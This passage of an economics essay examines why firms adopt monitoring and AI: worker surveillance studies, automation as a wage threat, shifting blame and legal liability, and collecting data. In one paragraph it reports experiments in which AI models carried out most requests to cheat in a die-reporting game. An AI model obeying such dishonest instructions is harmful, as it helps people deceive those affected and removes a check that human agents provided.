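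| Theft that the program detected | −$24 | −22% |
| Total revenue | +$2,975 | +7% |
| Drink sales | +$927 | +10.5% |

Drinks in this kind of restaurant have profit margins of 60% to 90%, so the extra drinks alone added about $560 to $830 a week in profit. A restaurant of this size with the industry's average margin of 3.5% would earn only about $1,500 a week in total.

Revenue rose by more than 100 times the fall in detected theft, and there are two possible explanations. Waiters who could no longer steal may have raised output by selling more and serving customers better to make up the lost income, since they live largely on tips. Or they may have been stealing far more than the program detected, in which case customers ate and drank no more than before and the extra revenue is money the waiters used to pocket.

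Tips are the best evidence that service improved. They rose about 0.3 percentage points, from 14.8% of the bill, and the data cover only card tips, which waiters can't easily misreport. Drinks also made up less than a third of the extra revenue, although most of the theft involved drinks. Hidden theft probably explains part of the extra revenue, but it would have to be very large and mostly involve food to explain all of it.

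Dismissals and better hiring don't explain the change, because employees who already worked there stole less and sold about $2 more an hour. Those who had stolen before were more likely to leave, but they rarely left within two weeks of a report, so most seem to have quit rather than been dismissed. Their hours stayed the same while they remained, and the other employees got about two more hours a week. The later version that Pierce and colleagues published in 2015 concludes that both the firms and the waiters' legitimate earnings benefited.

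### Trackers in Kenyan minibuses

An experiment in Nairobi comes closest to measuring output, pay and effort together. Most commuters there ride privately owned minibuses. An owner typically hires a driver by the day and sets a target for the money the driver must hand over. The driver keeps anything above the target and the owner pays for repairs, so a driver can earn more by leaving the road to get past a traffic jam, even if this damages the minibus.

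Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021), in *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, fitted trackers to 255 minibuses whose owners each had only one. The trackers recorded location, hours, distance and safety violations, but not fares. For six months, a randomly chosen half of the owners could see the data in an app. Drivers in both groups knew their minibuses had trackers, so any difference between the groups came from the owners' access to the data.

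Kenyan transit owners who saw the monitoring data lowered drivers' daily target by about 5%, which gave drivers less reason to take risks. By the fourth month, repair costs had fallen by roughly 45% and the owners' profits had risen by almost 14%, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). Owners also seemed more likely to buy another vehicle, although the evidence for this is weaker.

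Drivers earned the same as before but worked about 10% more hours, so their hourly pay fell about 9%. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) conclude in *Monitoring in small firms* that the owners changed the contract to get drivers to work harder and take less risk.

The 2021 paper uses a model of the contract to put a dollar value on these changes. Before monitoring, a driver's job was worth about $442 to the driver, counting future earnings and subtracting the strain of the work. Monitoring reduced that by $31, or 7%, and gave the owner about $41, so about three-quarters of the owner's gain came from the driver and only $10 was new value. The owner's gain is close to the $45 that owners said they would pay for the device. Commercial trackers cost around $600, which explains why few small owners had bought one.

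The $10 leaves out the benefits of safer driving to passengers and other road users. It may also leave out the benefit to drivers of no longer having to argue with a suspicious owner, because drivers in the model care only about money, effort and risk. When the experiment ended, 98% of drivers said they preferred to drive with the tracker, because owners trusted them more, though they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Their longer hours are easier to verify than this preference, and many already worked 14 hours a day.

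The owners' data also made the contract less wasteful, because careful driving avoids repairs that benefit nobody. In a business where carelessness costs little, the same tracker would mostly let owners get more hours out of the driver for the same pay.

### Software that reads the records

Trip recorders and trackers produce far more data than managers have time to read, and AI makes reading it cheaper. Suppose a call center's 100 employees handle 4,000 calls a day and a supervisor can listen to 50. If an employee is rude to a customer, the supervisor has about a 1% chance of hearing it. Software that transcribes and scores every call greatly raises the chance of detection, so the firm may not need to pay as much extra to keep its staff careful.

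The software's mistakes limit the saving. If it flags 20% of the days when an employee slacks off but also 5% of the days when they work hard, working hard lowers the daily risk of a flag by only 15 percentage points. A firm that fired people after a single flag would also dismiss honest employees after about 20 working days on average. It therefore has to pay someone to check the flags, or wait until an employee has many more of them than colleagues do. Otherwise good employees will want extra pay for the risk or leave.

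AI that plans shifts and assigns jobs may be valuable because it reduces idle time, as dispatching systems did in trucking. But the same software also records who was late. A firm may buy it to reduce idle time and then find that it can use the records to discipline workers, or for purposes unrelated to its staff. Writers in Braverman's tradition have begun to apply his analysis to AI, as in Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*. In their view, software that determines how office work is done would extend the separation of planning from doing to people who used to plan their own work.

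Surveys of executives provide little evidence that most firms want AI for control, though the American questionnaires didn't list control as a motive. Finance chiefs hoped AI would lead to better decisions, which could mean scoring employees but could just as well mean forecasting sales.

A useful test would give workplaces the same scheduling software but let managers see individual records in only some of them. If output rises equally in both groups, the gain comes from better planning, and any extra rise where managers see the records comes from supervision. Researchers would also need data on hours and pay, because the Kenyan owners' profits alone would have made monitoring look much better for everyone than it was.

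### Automation as a threat

A machine can lower wages even if the firm never buys it. Suppose an employee's work is worth $60 an hour to a firm and the employee could earn $20 elsewhere. If they split the $40 difference equally, the wage is $40. Now suppose a machine could do the work for $35 an hour. If wage talks fail, the firm can make $25 an hour using the machine and the employee can still earn $20 elsewhere, so an agreement gains the two sides only $15 an hour in total. Splitting that equally gives a wage of $27.50. The employee is then cheaper than the machine, so the firm doesn't adopt it.

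The threat of automation works only if employees believe it, so a firm may run a trial or announce a plan without intending to go further. It may even automate one site at a loss. Suppose a company has ten plants that each employ 200 people for 2,000 hours a year. Robots at one plant cost $2 million a year more than they save. If employees at the other nine then accept $1 an hour less, the company saves $3.6 million. Someone who studied only the automated plant would see a labor saving too small to justify the robots. Overall, the company gains $1.6 million a year, but society loses $2 million.

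Unions raise wages, which makes machines more attractive, but they can also resist new machines or demand a share of the savings, which makes machines less attractive. If unionized plants had more robots, that would not by itself show that managers wanted to weaken the union, because higher wages could be the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms bought more robots when minimum wages rose, and a minimum wage raises the cost of labor without giving workers any say over how they do their jobs. Evidence for the control explanation would have to show that unionized plants automate more than other plants that pay the same.

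Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that firms tend to automate jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere is similarly ambiguous. The extra pay may reflect a strong union, or the firm may offer it because it can't see how hard people work. In the second case, monitoring the worker may be cheaper than automating the job. In the earlier example, a $25 machine replaced a $30 worker. If $10 of the worker's hourly pay was there to discourage slacking, and a monitoring system that costs $1 an hour lets the firm cut that $10 to $1, the worker costs $22 in total and keeps the job at $9 an hour less. If the extra pay comes from a union contract, monitoring doesn't remove it, and the firm has more reason to automate or threaten to.

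## The case that firms automate to shift blame and legal risk

A record of who did what also helps settle who pays when something goes wrong. A firm might therefore value a system that shifts blame or costs to someone else, even if it saves little labor.

Suppose a bank uses software to judge loan applications, and the software wrongly rejects many good applicants. The public may blame the software, or the employee who approved its decisions, instead of the executives who bought it. Some contracts would also shift the legal liability by making the vendor pay the damages. If the bank remains liable, it may still be able to defend itself better by showing a court that it put every application through the same documented procedure. A company can get one of these benefits without the others, for example by avoiding public blame but still paying for all the damage.

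The adoption rule counts only the harm that a system adds, which is enough if the firm pays the same share of the harm before and after. Suppose a firm's work causes $1 million of harm a year, of which the firm pays 60%. It then adopts a system that raises the harm to $1.2 million but cuts the firm's share to 30%. The firm saves $240,000 a year because its bill falls from $600,000 to $360,000, while everyone else's losses rise from $400,000 to $840,000.

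### How much blame a delegate takes

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much punishment people avoid by letting someone else make an unfair decision. Students in Zurich played in groups of four for 20 points, each worth about $2.40. One player, the decider, could give everyone 5 points or choose an unfair split that gave the decider and a second player 9 points each and the other two 1 point each. The decider could also let the second player choose. One of the other two could then spend a point to take up to 7 points away from the rest of the group.

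Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When a delegate chose it for them, deciders lost only 1.31 points and the delegate lost 3.96. Deciders seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when the others could punish, compared with only 17% in a version without punishment. Delegating also earned deciders the most, because 40% of delegates chose the unfair split. When groups played ten rounds, punishment for delegating didn't increase, and deciders delegated more often in later rounds.

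Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by measuring responsibility as how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. Given how players actually chose, that probability was about 39% before the game began. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the delegate's choice of the unfair split raised it to 100%, so by this measure nearly all the responsibility lay with the delegate. Players still gave the decider about a quarter of the punishment, more than the measure would predict.

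In another version, deciders could delegate only to a die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. They lost 2.98 points to punishment when the die picked that split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. Delegating to a die removed about 36% of the punishment, while delegating to a person removed about 69%. If this carries over to firms, how much blame they avoid by using AI depends on whether people see AI as more like a person or a die.

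### Delegating to a machine

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 people at a German university solve ten picture puzzles. Each participant then decided whether another person's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. In one group the delegate was another participant, and in the other it was an algorithm with the same error rate. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4.

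Deciders in the algorithm group received €0.85 on average when they relied on their own answer and it was wrong, and €1.30 when they delegated to the algorithm and it was wrong. Delegating to a person made no significant difference, possibly because a wrong answer was an honest mistake and not a selfish choice as in Zurich. The algorithm result is fragile because it was the only one of Feier and colleagues' four such comparisons to reach statistical significance, and it did so narrowly (p = 0.041). Participants also didn't exploit the leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a gap that could easily be chance.

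People may also use a machine to avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants roll a die ten times in private, where no one could catch them cheating, and paid them a cent for each point they reported. They compared people who reported their own rolls with people who instructed a machine to report for them.

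| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people get a dishonest result without asking for one. A manager who tells pricing software to maximize revenue is in a similar position. Köbis and colleagues mention rental pricing software. The US Justice Department sued one maker of such software, RealPage, in 2024, accusing it of helping landlords fix rents.

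In the second experiment, which matters more for adoption, participants could choose whether to use the machine at all. Köbis and colleagues expected the vaguer controls to attract more users, but about half of the participants delegated whichever control they got. The chance to cheat with a clear conscience changed how people used the machine but not whether they used it.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or an AI model. In the die game, they asked the AI to cheat no more often than they asked people. But the AI models carried out about 60% to 95% of the requests for full cheating, while people carried out about 25% to 40%, even though obeying paid better. Newer models have replaced the ones Köbis and colleagues tested, so the exact rates are out of date. A firm that replaces employees with software may still lose people who would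 have refused an improper order.

Some people prefer a machine when a decision is morally uncomfortable. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked people to choose between a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven, or to hand off the choice. Among 800 participants, mostly students, 17% handed it to an AI when they could, compared with 6.75% who handed it to a person. The shares were 27.8% and 18.3% in larger German and American samples.

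Hüholt and Szech suspected that participants wanted to avoid responsibility, so they compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the donation was real, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7% and delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Participants who could use the AI also rated its moral judgment higher when the donation was real, as if they were persuading themselves. But in their own explanations, 44% of the students who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned responsibility. Most participants in every group made the decision themselves.

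### Evidence that blame stays with people

Other experiments suggest that people who work with AI get more of the blame for mistakes. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants from a minority group. Nobody knew which member had caused it. Participants rated a human paired with an AI 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, than a human paired with another human, even when they imagined themselves as that employee. This was apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently.

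*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) also suggests that an AI makes a slightly worse scapegoat than a person. When someone followed advice to be selfish, observers held a human adviser about 2 points more responsible than an AI. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a study in which managers felt more responsible for ethically questionable marketing when AI was involved.

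In *Ain't blaming you*, Ismagilova and Ploner (2025) found that people making risky financial decisions did not use algorithms more when a boss would judge them after seeing the outcome. If people used algorithms to avoid punishment, they should use them most in that situation.

The results of Feier and colleagues and of Nyilasy and colleagues conflict most, perhaps because the studies tested different situations. Feier's participants handed the whole task to the algorithm, while Nyilasy's shared it with the AI. When a person shares the task, observers have someone to blame, which suggests that a firm could protect itself better by keeping an employee involved than by automating the task completely.

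### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Elish's main examples are accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators, believing there was too much water, shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the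 plane and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver took the criminal blame, while Uber paid the victim's family a settlement. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

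Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story came out almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not have seen the error on their screens.

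Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, mostly in the United States, and not about who is legally liable. Her cases don't show that anyone automated to create a scapegoat, since plants and airlines employ operators for safety and to comply with regulations. But if firms did want a scapegoat, they would keep a person in place after the machine took over most of the work, and so save little labor. That prediction is hard to test because the law often requires the person anyway, as it does with the master of a ship.

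Office work now has similar positions, in which an employee signs off on what an AI has drafted. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave human resources and finance managers documents with deliberate errors. They varied only whether the documents were attributed to an "AI tool", an "AI employee" or a human employee. The label made no significant difference across the whole sample of 1,261 managers. But about 23% worked at organizations that list AI agents on their organization charts, and in this group the "AI employee" label moved about 9 percentage points of perceived accountability away from the manager. Managers in this group who saw that label also caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought a tool had written the document.

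The result comes from a subgroup of about 290 people split among three labels, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, reviewers feel less responsible specifically when firms present AI as a colleague, even though an AI can't be fired or sued. Shifting blame inside a company would then increase the harm without reducing the company's liability.

### When liability did drive adoption: chip cards

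The clearest case of firms buying technology because of liability involves chip card readers rather than AI. American shops used to read payment cards by their magnetic stripe, which criminals could easily copy onto a fake card. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless. But most shops had little reason to buy chip readers, because the bank that issued the card usually paid for counterfeit purchases made in person.

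In October 2015, the big card networks changed their contracts, without any new law, to shift who paid for some counterfeit card fraud. If a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop that could only read magnetic stripes, the loss fell on the shop's side. If the shop had a working chip reader, the issuing bank still paid.

Suppose a shop suffers $800 a year in counterfeit purchases and a chip reader costs $300 a year. In the adoption rule, the shop receives only its share s of the reader's reduction in expected harm. Before October 2015, s was about zero, so buying the reader would have lost the shop about $300 a year. Afterward, s was close to one, so buying it would have gained the shop about $500 a year. Only s had changed, while the reader, the cashier's wages and the amount of crime stayed the same.

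Visa counted about 390,000 American shops that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than 3 million by the end of 2018. It reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at shops that had upgraded. Chip readers saved no labor, and early ones made customers wait longer at the till.

The liability rule probably doesn't explain all of this growth. Banks were sending out chip cards at the same time, and the theft of card data from large retailers such as Target in 2013 had caused wide alarm. Gas stations provide a partial check, since they served the same customers with the same cards. The networks gave them until 2017 to upgrade their pumps, then postponed the deadline to 2021, and many stations kept their old readers for years. But replacing the reader in a pump costs far more than replacing one on a counter, so the stations might have been slow anyway.

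The card rule worked because it put the loss on whoever could prevent it cheaply. A shop that bought a reader moved the remaining liability back to the bank, but it also stopped most of the fraud. AI would fit this pattern only if adopting it lowered a firm's liability, and under current law adopting it often raises that liability.

### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for a trip after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the bereavement discount after traveling, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot", according to the decision quoted in *Re* (Low, 2024). The tribunal in British Columbia replied that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It found that Air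 Canada had not taken reasonable care and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

The case settled little in law, because this tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The outcome is still unsurprising, because the airline would normally have been liable if a call-center employee had given the same wrong answer. Using a chatbot instead didn't change the airline's liability, and it left the airline with no employee to blame.

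A larger American case concerns whether the vendor is liable as well. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software, and that it discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In 2024, the judge ruled that Workday could count as an agent of the employers, and so face discrimination claims itself. In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss the claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). She also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

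Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two November 10 filings in which Workday tries to limit the size of the case. Workday wants the judge to break up a group age discrimination claim that more than 15,000 people have joined, and it opposes nationwide groups that could include millions of applicants. It calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" and says each customer switches on and configures the features in question.

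The vendor therefore argues that the firms that adopted its software are responsible. If the judge accepts this defense, rejected applicants will have to sue employers one by one. If she doesn't, vendors will share the liability, but employers won't necessarily escape it, because American discrimination law already applies to their hiring decisions whatever tools they use.

Vendor contracts mostly leave the risk with the customer. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at one year's fees. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $50,000 a year for hiring software and settles a discrimination claim for $2 million could recover at most $50,000 from the vendor. Copyright is an exception, since Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend business customers against some claims over what their AI produces.

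The European Union is moving more liability to the makers of AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. The maker of a defective product has to compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, even if it wasn't careless. If the technology is so complex that a victim would struggle to prove the defect, a court can presume one. Makers can't avoid this liability to victims through a contract.

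A hospital that buys diagnostic AI in Europe will therefore find it easier to blame the vendor when a patient is injured, although the patient can still sue the hospital for negligence. If the hospital substantially modifies the system, it can become liable as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so cases like Mobley's and Moffatt's fall outside it.

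A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped in such cases by letting courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have applied to firms that use AI as well as to those that make it. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person unfairly refused a loan by an AI system must still rely mainly on national rules of proof, which keeps s low for the lender.

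### Insurers step back

Firms usually move the cost of accidents to an insurer. Many older policies didn't mention AI, but Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. Some insurers, including Munich Re, sell separate cover for AI failures.

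An insurance exclusion for AI raises the expected cost of using it most for firms with large assets. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a $10 million judgment. A large uninsured firm would pay an average of $20,000 a year. A small company with $1 million in assets can pay at most $1 million, so its expected cost is only $2,000 a year, and the victims bear the rest. Without insurance, small firms may have more reason than large ones to take the risk.

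### Standard procedures

Automation can help a firm in court even if no contract shifts its liability, because the firm can show that it acted as a careful firm would. Texas put this kind of defense into its AI law, in force since January 2026. A firm that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it otherwise substantially followed the risk guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

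American mortgage lenders can directly reduce their liability for errors by automating checks on borrowers. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company, buys loans from lenders, who normally promise that the borrower's details are correct and may have to buy the loan back if they aren't. Since the end of 2016, Fannie Mae has released lenders from part of this promise when its automated system has checked income, assets or employment against approved data sources. Automating these checks also saves clerks' time and speeds up the loan, so lenders' behavior can't show how much they value the protection.

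Records can also help people who sue the firm. Köbis and colleagues note that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than instructions to a person. A recruiter who dislikes older applicants affects the few hundred people whose applications they read, and may never write down a reason. Software that ranks applicants treats thousands in a similar way, which makes it easier for them to sue together.

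### Where this leaves the motive

Under the law in late 2026, using AI concentrates liability on most firms more than it shifts liability to others. They remain responsible to their customers and job applicants, usually recover little from the vendor, and may lose their insurance. Physical injuries in Europe are the main exception. Savings on liability are more plausible where victims never learn that software harmed them, like the patients in the printing example or an applicant who gets a standard rejection letter. These victims don't make claims, so the firm doesn't need a contract or a scapegoat to avoid liability.

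No known study measures liability shifting as a cause of AI adoption. The blame experiments involve individuals who play for small sums or imagine a workplace, and even there the evidence that people choose machines to escape blame is mixed. The new insurance exclusions could provide a test. Policies renew at different times of the year, so otherwise similar firms will lose their AI cover months apart. If liability matters much, firms should cut back on risky uses of AI soon after their renewal, but not on uses that are unlikely to lead to a claim.

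## The case that firms deploy AI to collect data

Firms may deploy AI to collect data that improves their products, though the same data can be used against them in court. Software that answers customers or monitors machines records each question, fault and correction, and its developers can train the next version on those records. A firm might therefore run a system at a loss for a while to collect this data, even if the system saves no labor.

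### How the loop works

Drivers who use Google Maps report how fast traffic is moving, which improves its predictions and attracts more drivers, who send in more reports. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, call this loop data-enabled learning. In their model, a product is worth this much to a customer:

b + f(n)

- b is the value of the product before the firm has learned anything from its customers.
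- n is the number of customers the firm has learned from.
- f(n) is the value that their records add. It rises with n up to a ceiling, after which more records don't help.

The loop protects a firm from rivals only if data from more customers keeps improving the product for a long time. If a firm learns nearly everything it can from its first 1,000 customers, a rival needs only 1,000 customers to catch up. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of smart thermostats. A thermostat soon learns what temperatures a household likes, which helps explain why Nest, the first maker, now has strong competitors.

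It also matters whether one customer's records improve the product for others. One household's preferred temperatures don't help a thermostat serve other households, so they don't help the firm win new customers. They do make that household reluctant to switch, because a new thermostat would have to learn its preferences again. Traffic reports, by contrast, help every driver. In the model, the same firm wins the market in both cases, but it earns more when the records help everyone.

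Even valuable data gives a firm little protection if rivals can get similar data. The Japanese start-up Vaak trained software to spot shoplifters on 100,000 hours of shop video, but Hagiu and Wright point out that other start-ups could obtain similar video fairly easily. Rivals can also copy improvements they can see, such as a new feature in an app, but improvements that stay inside the firm, such as a better way of assigning callers to call-center staff, are much harder to copy.

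### A deployment that loses money at first

Suppose a company maintains supermarket freezers for a fixed fee, so it pays for emergency repairs itself. For $300,000 a year, it can fit the freezers with sensors and run software that predicts failures. At first, the software has data on few failures and misses most new ones. After a year of records, it predicts many more, and after two years it stops improving. The company employs the same number of mechanics throughout.

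| Year | Repair costs avoided | Cost of the system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $300,000 | −$200,000 |
| 2 | $380,000 | $300,000 | $80,000 |
| 3 to 5 | $420,000 a year | $300,000 a year | $120,000 a year |

If the company could otherwise earn 10% a year on its money, the later gains are worth $344,000 in year one, so the system yields a net gain of $144,000. In the adoption rule, the $344,000 belongs in G in the first year, because the company gets it only by collecting that year's records.

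Now suppose that in year three a vendor starts selling software that already predicts freezer failures as well as the company's does. The company's rivals buy it and cut their fees, and the company has to cut its own. The early start then gains the company only $80,000, all in year two, which doesn't cover the first year's loss. It would have done better to wait and buy the vendor's software.

A firm also needs enough money to get through the first year. *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*, a theoretical paper by Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues (2019), concludes that small firms that use data well can overtake larger ones if they can finance their early losses.

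### Discounts for monitored driving

Car insurance provides some of the best measurements of what data is worth to a firm. Many American insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive, a practice called telematics. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the first major such program, using records of more than a million customers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months to record speeding, hard braking, night driving and mileage. Those who joined got a discount of about 5%, and their later prices depended partly on their driving score.

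The program created value in three ways:

Jin and Vasserman found that customers made about 30% fewer claims while the device was recording than afterward, relative to the trend among unmonitored customers. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, also found that drivers became safer after taking out a policy that monitored their driving. The effect in Jin and Vasserman's study may not apply to everyone, because drivers who refuse a device may be less able to change their habits.

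Monitoring data can help insurers set better prices because drivers' scores predicted their claims after the device was removed. The best-scoring fifth of monitored drivers later made about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst fifth made about 40% more. Accidents are too rare for an insurer to judge a driver's risk quickly from claims alone.

The scores gave the insurer an advantage over rivals, who couldn't see them. Suppose rivals expect a driver to cost $400 a year in claims and charge $500, but the monitoring insurer knows the driver will cost only $280. If it charges $460, the driver saves $40 by staying and the insurer earns $180, compared with the $100 its rivals would expect to earn.

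Jin and Vasserman valued the program by estimating how customers choose insurance and simulating the market without monitoring. Averaged over all drivers, most of whom weren't monitored, the program was worth $11.60 a year to each driver and $7.90 to the insurer. Rival insurers lost $6.20, so the total gain was $13.30, 64% of which came from safer driving.

Most of the insurer's private return therefore came from its rivals. Insurers as a group gained only $1.70 per driver, and without the safer driving they would have lost money. The insurer collected the data for itself, but society still gained more than the insurer did. The estimates of rivals' losses are less certain because they assume that all insurers have the same costs.

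A law that made the insurer share its scores would weaken its reason to collect them. Jin and Vasserman simulated the prices that would earn the insurer the most, with and without such a law:

| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices, private data | Most profitable prices, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of all drivers monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
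| Change in yearly benefit per driver | — | +$4.70 | +$2.20 |
| Change in total yearly gain per driver | — | +$8.40 | +$2.90 |

If the insurer kept its data private, it would offer a large discount to get more drivers to join its program and recover the money later through higher prices. If it shared the data, rivals could lure away the drivers it had found to be safe, so it would invest less in the program. Jin and Vasserman's conclusion that sharing would hurt consumers holds only in comparison with prices the insurer never charged. Compared with its actual prices, drivers would gain slightly. The simulation also assumes that rivals wouldn't start their own programs.

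Few drivers joined, partly because the average driver would need $93 in benefits to accept the device. Monitoring a driver cost the insurer only about $35, including overheads, so its main difficulty was persuading people to hand over the data.

### Data and the growth of large firms

Large firms have more customers and so collect more records, which could help them grow further. *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* (Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2018) describes another way that data helps large firms grow. A large firm with a long history has produced more information for investors to analyze. As computers get faster, investors can use that information to forecast the firm's profits more accurately, which makes its shares less risky to own. The firm can then raise money more cheaply and expand. A company that raises $100 million at 7.5% a year instead of 8% saves $500,000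 a year.

Begenau and colleagues' model only weakly supports the idea that firms adopt AI to collect data. In the model, investors use data about the firm, whereas the insurer's data was about its customers. A firm gets cheaper capital by being large and well documented, whether or not it has deployed anything to collect data. But the model suggests that better data analysis can widen the gap between large and small firms even if it doesn't improve anyone's products.

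### Who gets the records

The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study ran its own program and kept the data. Most firms instead rent AI from a vendor, and the contract determines what the vendor may do with their data. If the freezer company rents its software, the vendor might train a model on the failure records that the company lost money collecting in year one, then sell that model to the company's rivals in year three.

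Removing names from a customer's data doesn't stop an AI system from learning about the customer's business. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, describes a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor 20 years of equipment-failure records. Even after the vendor deletes everything that identifies a person, the system can still learn which faults the manufacturer takes seriously and which repairs worked.

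TermScout, a company that analyzes contracts, found in March 2025 that 92% of AI vendor contracts claimed rights to use data beyond what the service needed (Blake, 2026, *AI Vendor Contracts Claim Broad Data Rights in 92%*). This figure doesn't measure how many vendors train models on customers' records, since such rights can also cover uses like measuring how well a product performs. However, *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that standard software clauses do give vendors broad rights to train on source code, financial records and legal documents.

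The terms also depend on the customer. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts programmers' code, sells Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24 it would train its models on what individual users typed and what Copilot suggested, unless the users opted out. It excluded business and enterprise accounts. GitHub explained that training on data from Microsoft employees had already led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages.

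So GitHub considers the records useful but forgoes them in order to sell to organizations, apparently because business customers care more about keeping their code private than GitHub cares about training on it. This suggests that vendors' desire for data explains cheap plans for individuals better than it explains sales to large companies.

Data can still explain why some vendors sell below cost. Suppose an established product is worth $140 a month to each customer and would not improve with more data. A newcomer's product is worth $100 a month now but would be worth $160 after a year of collecting customers' records. Both cost the same to run, and the established vendor charges only its costs. The newcomer has to charge $40 a month less to win customers, so it loses $480 per customer in the first year. After that, it can charge $20 a month more than its costs and recover the loss in two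 more years. If the records could raise the product's value only to $135, the newcomer would never recover the loss.

A new vendor wants customers quickly because, until it has their records, it is selling an inferior product at a loss. The discount lowers C for the adopting firm, so a labor saving too small to cover the full price may be enough. The firm could then be adopting AI to save labor while the vendor sells it to collect data. Low prices alone don't prove that the vendor is after data, since vendors also discount to win customers who will later find it hard to switch.

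### What business records sell for

After Spirit Airlines shut down in 2026, Google agreed to pay $10 million for the airline's internal data, including about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, to improve its products and AI models. The next-highest bidder, the hiring platform Mercor, offered $7.5 million (Bomey 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). A judge approved the sale in November after Google accepted limits on the data, such as leaving out employees' medical and disciplinary records (Smalley 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*).

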